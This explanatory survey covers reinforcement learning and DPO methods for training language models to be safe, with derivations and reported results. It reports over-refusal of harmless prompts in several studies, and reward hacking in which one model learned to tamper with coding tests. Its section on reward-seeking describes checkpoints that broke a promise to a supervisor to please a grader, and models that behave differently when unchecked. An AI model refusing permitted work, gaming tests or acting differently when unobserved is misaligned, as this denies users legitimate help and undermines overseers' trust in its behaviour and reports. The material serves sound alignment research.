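Li and colleagues found that training the critic on only three widely spaced tokens per answer cut its error by 36% near the start of an answer, 11% in the middle and 21% near the end. It also made the policy updates steadier for most of the run. The experiment used maths problems marked right or wrong, so the size of the effect on safety rewards is unclear. In a simple maze game the flattening got worse as the maze grew, which suggests that flattening matters less for short refusals than for long chains of reasoning.

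Unnormalised advantages destabilise training when the critic misjudges the overall level of reward. Suppose a refusal earns 2, a compliant answer earns 1, and the critic predicts 3 for both. The advantages are −1 and −2, so the update pushes down the probability of both responses. Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch average and divides by the standard deviation, which turns these into +1 and −1.

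Batch size matters because each update averages over a sample of answers, and a small sample may be unrepresentative by chance. Increasing the batch from 64 to 512 answers cuts the random error in the average by a factor of about 2.8.

A frozen reference model becomes stale as the policy improves. The KL penalty keeps pulling the policy back towards the SFT model, and the pull gets stronger as training continues. One fix is to update the reference slowly, as a running average of the policy's weights.

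### How much the tuning matters

Xu and colleagues added these last three fixes to PPO one at a time. They tested dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and programming with a 34-billion-parameter model. The dialogue score comes from a separate reward model that was not used in training. The programming scores are the percentage of problems the model solved in at least one of five attempts.

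| Training | Dialogue score | Introductory problems | Interview problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

On dialogue, plain PPO achieved about 94% of the total improvement over SFT, and the three fixes together added only 0.012. On introductory programming problems, plain PPO more than halved the SFT model's pass rate, and the fixes raised it from 18.0% to 44.4%.

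This suggests that safety training on short dialogue depends much less on these fixes than training on programming does, probably because the rewards differ. The programming reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise, for answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Dialogue answers were at most 256 tokens long, and a learned reward model gave each one a graded score, so nearly every sample carried some information.

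These results warrant caution because the two experiments used models of different sizes, and an average score for general quality could easily hide a small rise in the share of harmful answers. Some settings also harm dialogue training. With the KL weight, beta, at 0.05 or 0.1, the dialogue score was about 0.72, but at 0.2 it fell to 0.629, a loss about seven times as large as the gain from all three fixes. Safety training for reasoning models may also be more like the programming case, since the answers are long and the reward is often just a safe or unsafe label.

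### Safety rewards that give no signal

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, studied that setting directly. If the model answers a given prompt safely with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both safe and unsafe ones, and so gives GRPO something to learn from, is

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If the model answers a prompt safely half the time, a group of eight answers will contain both safe and unsafe ones 99% of the time. That figure falls to 57% if the model answers safely 10% of the time, and to under 8% if it does so 1% of the time. The model therefore learns least from the prompts it handles least safely. In the reported runs on harmful prompts with a safe-or-unsafe reward, about half of all groups were entirely unsafe.

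These groups can also do harm. Many GRPO recipes add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping answers varied. When every advantage is zero, only this bonus and the KL penalty still act on the policy. If the two have equal weight and the reference model splits its probability 90% to 10% between two harmful answers, the optimal split is 75% to 25%. The model's harmful answers become more varied without the model becoming any safer. Chen and colleagues observed this in training, where unsafe answers to difficult prompts grew steadily more diverse.

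Results from ordinary GRPO also varied a great deal between models. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and how often it refused harmless prompts from XSTest, before and after training.

| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% → 32.6% | 8.3% → 32.0% | 0.8% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% → 27.7% | 4.5% → 2.2% | 0.4% → 2.0% |
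| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.0% → 31.9% | 63.6% → 24.0% | 1.2% → 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3% → 18.8% | 54.0% → 7.7% | 0.4% → 25.6% |

After GRPO training, one model became almost four times as likely to comply with StrongREJECT requests, while another became much safer but started refusing a quarter of harmless prompts. A developer who tested GRPO on a single model could reach very different conclusions depending on the model.

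Chen and colleagues tried three existing remedies for vanishing advantages on Qwen3-8B, and none lowered the average error across their safety tests. Adding an SFT term that trains the model on a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt did help, raising the share of safe answers sampled during training from 24% to 50%. They were promoting their own method, but the result fits the mathematics, since rescaling rewards cannot direct training towards a safe answer that the model never produces.

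The same limitation can protect a model that is already safe. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes GRPO runs in which a simulated user supplied the reward, so harmful answers that pleased the user could score well. GRPO can reinforce only behaviour the model produces fairly regularly, so earlier safety training limits what the model can learn from the flawed reward.

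Combining rewards is another source of instability. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, wanted a model to consider the harmful reading of a prompt in its reasoning and then answer safely. They rewarded harmful content in the reasoning, up to a cap, and safety in the answer, and trained the model with GRPO using the sum as a single reward for the whole output. The safety of the answers levelled off early, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful, well past what the task needed. This spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. Training became stable when they rewarded the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens separately. A summed reward doesn't show which part of the output earned it, and a flat critic creates the same problem.

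### A rising score and falling quality

A PPO run can also converge smoothly and still produce a bad model. The reward model approximates what people want, and PPO trains the language model to give answers that score highly, including those that score highly by mistake. The result is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls.

It is expensive to measure, because people would have to judge answers at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. PPO then maximised a small model's score while the large model tracked the true quality. Quality rose at first and then fell, and the curve fitted a simple formula:

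$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here R is the gain in true quality, d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. R peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b times d. For example, with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.5, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 7, with a gain of 1.36. Beyond a divergence of about 55, the trained policy is worse than the starting one.

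Larger reward models had a smaller b, while a stayed about the same. Cutting b to 0.4 in the example moves the peak to a divergence of about 20 and raises the gain to 1.79, so a modest improvement in the reward model allows much more optimisation before the gain starts to fall. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise noticeably more than one with 1.2 billion.

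In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality depended only on how far the policy had drifted. The KL penalty reduced drift, which has the same effect as stopping training early, but it did not make a given amount of drift any safer. This fits poorly with the usual account of the penalty, though they warn that the finding may be sensitive to their settings.

In the PPO runs reported in *RAFT* (2023), true quality usually began to fall when the reward model's score levelled off or rose more slowly, so developers can treat that as a signal to stop training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but less so with each round. Xu and colleagues argue that DPO can exploit similar gaps in the preference data, so switching to it may not avoid the problem.

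Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that an over-optimised model has improved at the task it was given, but that the task itself was wrong. Testing on new prompts with the same reward model therefore won't reveal the problem, and detecting it requires a different evaluator, preferably a person.

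### Drift into refusal

Gao and colleagues measured general instruction following, where over-optimised answers can go wrong in many ways. In safety training, refusal is the one obvious shortcut, because it is always a safe answer to a harmful prompt and is much easier to learn than a careful reply to each request.

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO on only harmful prompts, using a safety reward. The reward quickly reached its maximum, so the reward curve looked like that of a successful run, but the answers became much shorter and the model started refusing harmless and ambiguous prompts too.

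The reward for harmless prompts discourages refusal by scoring it lower than compliance. For example, a prompt might look equally typical of harmful and harmless requests, with a correct reply earning 1 and a wrong one 0. If 90% of the training prompts are harmful, refusing this prompt earns 0.9 on average and complying earns 0.1. If only 10% are harmful, the figures are reversed. If all of them are harmful, complying always earns 0. The mix of training prompts therefore determines how suspicious a prompt has to look before the model refuses it.

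Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts in the training mix from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the model safer, but it refused more and reasoned less. They used separate reward models to score answers to harmful prompts for safety and answers to harmless prompts for helpfulness. Including harmless prompts that look harmful reduced refusals with no loss of safety. These prompts probably help most, because a model can easily learn to comply with a request for a recipe without learning where the boundary between harmful and harmless requests lies.

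The choice of preference pairs, made before PPO starts, can cause the same drift. In one test, Xu and colleagues trained the reward model only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. Such pairs contain no information about which of two safe answers is more helpful. After PPO with this reward model, the language model often refused to answer, and its helpfulness score dropped from 1.69 to −8.04. Its safety rate also dropped, from 99.5% to 94.9%, despite the extra refusals.

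Chen and colleagues had a similar problem when adding the reference answers raised over-refusal on Qwen3-8B to 14.4%. For harmless prompts, they set the reward to the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores. If a needless refusal scores 1.0, 0.1 and 0.7, its reward drops from 1.0 to 0.6, below that of a good answer with 0.9 on all three. They also added a KL penalty for diverging from the original model on harmless prompts only, which leaves the model free to change its answers to harmful ones. Each change alone left over-refusal at 6.6% or more, but together they reduced it to 1.2%.

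### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can also spread traits that nobody rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy policy trained with GRPO, in which the reward depended on a hidden quality of each answer. A separate trait had no effect on the reward, but it became more common when it was positively correlated with that quality and rarer when the correlation was negative. The Price equation, which biologists use to predict how traits spread under natural selection, closely matched the changes. The trait could not spread if no answer showed it.

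One trait that could spread in this way is attention to the grader, the person or program that scores the model's answers. A model that works out what the grader rewards will score well in almost any training environment. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, this model behaves exactly like one that shares their aims, so the developers can't tell the two apart from the reward curve or an ordinary safety test.

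Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They fine-tuned copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what different parties prefer. One copy was trained on documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They call the model *reward-seeking* if the copies' behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference. The opposing preferences matter because a model told only what the grader likes might reasonably assume that users like it too.

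They first checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. The results changed little between checkpoints when the documents set users against the company's leadership, with no grader involved.

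In one honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. When the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, an early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time and a late checkpoint 87%. With the preferences swapped, the rates were 24% and 9%. The gap between the two conditions also widened from the early to the late checkpoint in a second test, on falsifying reports.

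Training that rewards cheating has a similar effect. One version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, had learned to pass coding tests by tampering with them. On one coding style, its shift towards the grader's supposed preference averaged 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

Reward-seeking matters for safety training because the remedies for over-refusal don't address it. Adding harmless prompts or improving the reward model changes what the grader rewards, and a reward-seeking model would adapt to the change. It might refuse harmful requests because it expects the grader to check, and behave differently where it expects no check.

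The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, o3. Those checkpoints had no safety training, so the results do not show how much reward-seeking survives in a released model. Most of the tests were also short, fairly simple coding tasks. The invented documents may have changed more than the beliefs they targeted, and more capable models may notice that someone has planted the beliefs. Højmark and colleagues also had to refine the documents and the training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. The rise in reward-seeking between early and late checkpoints is the most reliable finding, since a bias in the documents would affect both.

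## How DPO is used to train a model to be safe

DPO does not need the critic, the reward model or the repeated sampling that make PPO hard to run. Its loss has no term specific to safety, so what the model learns about safety depends on which answers the preference pairs contain and which answer in each pair is marked as preferred. Several variants of DPO also change the labels or the loss.

### Deriving the loss

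Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective that DPO shares with PPO, the average reward minus the KL penalty. For a single prompt x, some algebra splits this objective into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The policy π* and the quantity Z(x) are:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

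Z(x) is the normaliser that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It does not depend on the policy, so training cannot change the first part. The KL divergence in the second part is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

In the earlier example, with a 10% refusal rate, rewards of 2 and 0, and β = 1, the normaliser is 0.1 × e² + 0.9 × 1 = 1.64. The best policy, which refuses 45% of the time, scores log 1.64 = 0.49 on the objective.

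The next step is to solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \log Z(x)\right)$$

An answer's reward is therefore beta times the log-ratio of its probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In the example, the refusal's log-ratio is log(0.451/0.1) = 1.51, and adding the constant, 0.49, gives its reward of 2. The compliant answer's log-ratio is −0.49, so adding the same constant gives its reward of 0.

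Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^188 answers of 40 tokens. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers have the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) cancels:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right)$$

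The last step puts the policy being trained in place of the unknown π* and adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

The DPO loss is the loss for training a reward model, with beta times a log-ratio in place of the score. Minimising it fits a reward function and finds the best policy for that reward at the same time. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, some policy can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. In theory, therefore, dropping the separate reward model loses nothing. In practice, the preference pairs cover only a tiny part of the possible answers, and the loss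 does not directly constrain the rest.

### What one pair does to the model

For each pair of answers, training needs the log-probability of both under the policy and under the frozen reference model. For example, the preferred answer might be a refusal and the rejected answer harmful, with beta set to 0.1.

| Answer | Log-probability under the reference model | Log-probability under the trained policy | Change |
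|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (preferred) | −10 | −9 | +1 |
| Harmful answer (rejected) | −8 | −12 | −4 |

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After training, the margin is 1 − (−4) = 5. Multiplying by beta gives 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474.

Most of this improvement came from suppressing the harmful answer, which is now about 55 times less likely, while the refusal is only 2.7 times more likely. The loss depends only on the margin, so it would also be 0.474 if the log-probability of the refusal had fallen to −11 and that of the harmful answer to −14. This makes a failure called likelihood displacement possible.

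Beta sets how far the policy must move from the reference model to match the labellers' preferences. If labellers prefer the refusal 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is about 1. To match that gap, the log-odds of the refusal over the other response must rise by 10 from the reference model's value if beta is 0.1, but by only 2 if beta is 0.5. A smaller beta therefore lets the model drift further from the reference model, as in PPO.

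The gradient of the loss shows how hard each pair pushes:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w|x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l|x)\big)\big]$$

Here m is the margin. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−βm). In the example, the weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 once the margin reaches 5. At a margin of 50 it would be below 0.01, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training. At a margin of −20, where the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round, the weight would be 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. The likely reason is that the updates then keep lowering the probability of rejected answers without weakening.

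The derivation assumes that the reference model generated the answers in the preference pairs. Developers often use a public dataset, however, and may not have the model that generated its answers. Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model to imitate the preferred answers, which brings it closer to the data.

### How safety enters through the pairs

Safety training with DPO needs harmful prompts with a preferred safe answer and a rejected harmful one, as well as harmless prompts with a preferred helpful answer and a rejected refusal. For example, if a user asks how to kill a computer process, the preferred answer gives the command and the rejected one declines to discuss killing.

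If the dataset has no pairs in which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal, the model may learn to over-refuse, as it can under PPO. The pairs also limit how good the safe answers can be. If a curt refusal is always preferred to a detailed harmful answer, DPO makes curt refusals more likely. To teach the model to redirect the user or give safe partial help, the dataset needs pairs in which such an answer is preferred to a curt refusal.

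Many public datasets were not built with a single winner in mind. SafeRLHF, for example, has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The table shows how the rule that Xu and colleagues used merges them when A is the more helpful answer:

| Answer A | Answer B | Winner by helpfulness alone | Winner after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | A | A |
| Safe | Unsafe | A | A |
| Unsafe | Safe | A | B |
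| Unsafe | Unsafe | A | The less harmful one |

The labels conflict in the third row. A detailed answer to a dangerous question is often more helpful than a refusal, so training on helpfulness labels alone would reward the harmful answer. In the fourth row, the loss raises the probability of the less harmful answer relative to the other, though a developer wants neither.

### Plain DPO on safety pairs

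*Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (Alami, Almansoori and colleagues, 2025) reports an early large test of plain DPO for safety. The experiments, run in 2024, used Falcon 11B, an open model from the Technology Innovation Institute. The researchers built 47,077 pairs from SafeRLHF data, each with a safer and a less safe answer, and trained separate copies of the model with DPO and ten related losses. They tested these models on ALERT, a benchmark with about 14,000 harmful prompts and 31,000 adversarial versions, and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to judge the answers.

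The best variants raised the overall safety rate from 57.64% to 99.90%, and plain DPO came close. It raised the safety rate on the ordinary prompts from 64.42% to 99.30% and cut the attack success rate on the adversarial prompts from 45.60% to 1.04%.

Alami and colleagues concluded that the training reduced general ability, especially in mathematics. The scores below are fractions of the maximum on six standard tests.

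| Test | Before | After plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.387 | 0.373 |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 0.426 | 0.428 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.286 | 0.293 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Multi-step reasoning over stories (MuSR) | 0.425 | 0.400 |
| Broad professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.253 | 0.260 |

The mathematics score fell by two thirds, but it was only 1.2% before the training, so the drop is weak evidence of lost ability. The model trained with IPO, a variant that replaces DPO's loss with a squared error, showed a clearer decline. It had the highest safety rate on ordinary prompts, 99.87%, but its score for following instructions fell from 0.387 to 0.274. Alami and colleagues favoured another variant, noise contrastive alignment, which kept or improved most of the general scores and reached a safety rate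 of 97.97%.

The study does not measure over-refusal. ALERT counts a refusal as safe, and none of the six general tests contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A model that refused anything suspicious could therefore have produced much the same results.

### Constrained DPO and the price of harm

Safe RLHF, the PPO method with a separate cost model, handles the conflict between helpfulness and safety with a multiplier λ that acts as a price on harm. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, brought this idea to DPO. Their method combines the reward r and the cost c of each answer into one score, then uses it to choose a new winner for each pair:

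$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y), \qquad P_\lambda(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\lambda(x,y_1) - r_\lambda(x,y_2)\big)$$

Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, and a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. The combined score is the reward minus λ times the cost. At λ = 0, the refusal is preferred only 12% of the time. At λ = 0.4, the scores are 1.4 for the harmful answer and 1.8 for the refusal, and the refusal is preferred 60% of the time. At λ = 1, the scores are −1 and 3, and the refusal is preferred 98% of the time.

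The method runs ordinary DPO on the relabelled pairs, estimates the average cost of the new policy's answers, and adjusts λ, which is also known as the dual variable:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - C_{\text{limit}})\big)$$

λ rises and falls as it does in Safe RLHF, and η sets the step size. Each new value of λ requires new labels and another DPO run. The method also needs a trained reward model and cost model, so it is less simple than standard DPO, although it still avoids reinforcement learning.

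Liu and colleagues tested constrained DPO on Llama-2-7B and compared it with Beaver-v1, a Safe RLHF model trained with PPO. They used five answers to each of 2,000 prompts. Trained models scored each answer for helpfulness and harmfulness, and the limit on the average harmfulness score, called the cost, was 0.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
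| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Plain DPO produced the most helpful answers and the most harmful ones. Liu and colleagues call λ = 0.4 the best setting because it has the highest reward of any model that meets the cost limit. Costs at that setting averaged −0.58, but with a reported spread of 16.70. If they roughly follow a bell curve, nearly half of the answers had a cost above zero, which marks them as unsafe. For a developer who cares about individual answers, λ = 1 looks better.

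A later method gets by with one extra model. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, first train a policy π_help with ordinary DPO on helpfulness labels. They then use its log-ratios in place of a reward model while training on harmlessness labels. If y_s is the safer answer and y_u the more harmful one, the loss for a pair simplifies to

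$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_s|x)}{\pi_{\text{help}}(y_s|x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_u|x)}{\pi_{\text{help}}(y_u|x)}\right)\right)$$

This is the DPO loss again, with the helpful model as the reference and β/λ in place of β. Giving harm more weight is thus the same as weakening the KL penalty in a second, safety-only stage. Du and colleagues report better results than SafeDPO on SafeRLHF's test prompts. Beaver-v3, the last of the three Safe RLHF models, did better still, but training it takes more memory. The scoring models came from the same project as Beaver-v3, which may have helped it.

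### SafeDPO: reordering the pairs

Limits on average cost allow some harmful answers as long as others are safe enough to offset them. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) aim to make every answer safe. They set the reward of any unsafe answer to minus infinity. The formula for the best policy multiplies an answer's probability under the reference model by an exponential of its reward, which is zero for unsafe answers, so they get no probability. This works only if the reference model gives safe answers some minimum probability on every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, because a refusal is always available.

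With such a reward, a safe answer beats an unsafe one with certainty, however unhelpful it is. The method can therefore skip the reward and cost models and apply three rules to the helpfulness pairs:

- If the preferred answer is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

The first two rules match Xu and colleagues' merging rule, but the third differs. Discarding pairs in which both answers are harmful avoids rewarding one for being less harmful than the other. However, the discarded prompts are probably among those the model handles worst, and it learns nothing from them during DPO.

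SafeDPO also adds a margin Δ to pairs in which a safe answer beats an unsafe one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta m - (h_l - h_w)\,\Delta\big)\big]$$

Here m is the difference between the two log-ratios, as in ordinary DPO. The label h is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. In the worked example, the value inside σ was 0.5 after training. Setting Δ to 5 changes it to −4.5, which gives a loss of 4.51 and raises the weight on the update from 0.38 to 0.99. The margin therefore gives safety pairs more weight in training. Any finite margin leaves the theoretical optimum unchanged, because unsafe answers already have zero probability there.

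The experiments used about 27,000 training pairs and a 7-billion-parameter model. On about 3,000 test prompts, the safety rate was roughly 97% when scored by a trained cost model and 100% when scored by GPT-4. The rate was already high with the margin Δ set to 0, so most of the gain in safety came from the reordering. Very large margins were harmful, with helpfulness dropping at Δ = 50.

Kim and colleagues used XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, to measure over-refusal. They counted partial refusals of harmless prompts as over-refusal. SACPO, an earlier method, trains a model first for helpfulness and then for safety.

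| Training | Over-refusal | Safety rate on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, without pairs whose winner is unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Removing the pairs that reward harm helped only a little, while reversing them made a large difference. In the reversed pairs, the harmful answer was also the more useful one, and safety training needs to teach the model not to prefer such answers. SafeDPO got a perfect score on the 200 prompts, but it over-refused about four times as much as Safe RLHF. The perfect score is also uncertain, since a model that fails 1.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 200 prompts.

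Human ratings only partly support the claim that SafeDPO preserves helpfulness. Five annotators rated answers to 100 test questions for safety and helpfulness. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, almost the same as Safe RLHF (0.932 and 0.497). The SFT model scored 0.43 for safety but 0.868 for helpfulness. GPT-4, however, had rated SafeDPO the most helpful of all. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 counts safety as part of helpfulness, so a model judge may miss much of the helpfulness lost in safety training.

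### BSO: matching ratios

*SafeDPO* presents the margin as an addition that strengthens training. In *BSO*, from May 2026, Nguyen and colleagues derive it from the objective. They subtract a fixed penalty C from the reward of any unsafe answer. The best policy then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} \cdot \left(\frac{P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l)}{P(y_l \text{ beats } y_w)}\right)^{1/\beta} \cdot e^{-C(s_w - s_l)/\beta}$$

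P is the probability that labellers find one answer more helpful than the other, and s is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request 10% of the time, labellers find the compliant answer more helpful 73% of the time, β is 1 and C is 3. The 73% preference corresponds to a helpfulness gap of 1 in favour of complying. Subtracting this from the penalty of 3 leaves a net gap of 2 in favour of refusing, as in the earlier example. The ratio of refusing to complying is then 1/9 × e^2 ≈ 0.82, so the best policy refuses about 45% of the time.

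Training can therefore aim to match a ratio. For each pair, the policy implies a ratio R, which estimates the odds that the losing answer is the more helpful one:

$$R = \left(\frac{\pi(y_l|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)^{\beta} e^{-C(s_w - s_l)}$$

The loss measures how far R is from the odds in the data, using a Bregman divergence, a family of distance-like measures that each come from a convex function h:

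$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BSO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[h'(R)\,R - h(R) - h'(1/R)\big]$$

Nguyen and colleagues proved that every suitable h leads to the same ideal policy, given a flexible enough model. One choice of h gives log(1 + R), which is the SafeDPO loss with C as the margin. The choice of h still matters in real training because it determines how much weight each pair gets. SafeDPO's weight is R/(1 + R), which cannot exceed 1. The weight in BSO's preferred version is (R^(1+k) + R^(−k))/4, where k is a small constant, and it has no upper limit. Both weights are 0.5 when R is 1, but when R is 7.4, SafeDPO's is 0.88 and BSO's is 2.9 with k at 0.2.

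BSO therefore concentrates on pairs in which a safe answer is preferred to an unsafe one. Nguyen and colleagues also apply SafeDPO's rules for swapping and discarding pairs. They trained models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters and, at both sizes, reported higher helpfulness and a higher safety rate than SFT, Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO, though the advantage was smaller on the larger model.

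The method seems sensitive to its settings. The best values were C = 30 and k = 0.2, and both measures collapsed when k reached 0.6. With the best settings, the formula gives a safe-over-unsafe pair an initial weight of around 10^15, compared with 0.5 for other pairs. The runs also capped the size of each gradient, which probably influenced the outcome a lot. Results on two small models are weak evidence of an advantage over SafeDPO, but the derivation is still useful because it explains what the margin means.

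### Safety first, then helpfulness

Developers usually keep training a model after safety training, and later training for helpfulness could undo it. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested this on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over several steps. Most of the requests were legitimate, but the agent could handle them unsafely. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's metformin dose without specifying the amount. Before safety training, the model guessed a dose and entered it in the medical record, but afterwards it asked the user to confirm the new dose.

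The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Plaut had 27 models attempt every task, and two judges scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Pairs of attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points became the DPO training data. Plaut trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, using the judge that had not labelled their training data.

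Plaut had expected the original models to be safe and helpfulness training to spoil them. They turned out to be unsafe already, tending to act at the first opportunity without checking. Plaut therefore trained them for safety first and then for helpfulness, with the safety-trained model as the new reference, and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety}(S \text{ then } H) - \text{safety}(H \text{ only})}{\text{safety}(S \text{ only}) - \text{safety}(H \text{ only})}$$

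For example, if training on helpfulness alone gave a safety score of 1.5, safety alone gave 2.5, and safety followed by helpfulness gave 2.34, the persistence would be 84%. The actual average across the four models was also 84%, with beta at either 0.05 or 0.1. In contrast, only 11% of the helpfulness gain persisted through later safety training with beta at 0.05, and 4% with beta at 0.1.

The KL penalty, which pulls the model towards its safety-trained version, doesn't easily explain this, because the first stage had the same kind of penalty and still changed the models a great deal. Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behaviour overlap for agents, so a safety-trained model may already be about as helpful as it can be. Refusing harmful requests in a chat overlaps less with helpfulness, and earlier studies of chat models often found that further training weakened refusals.

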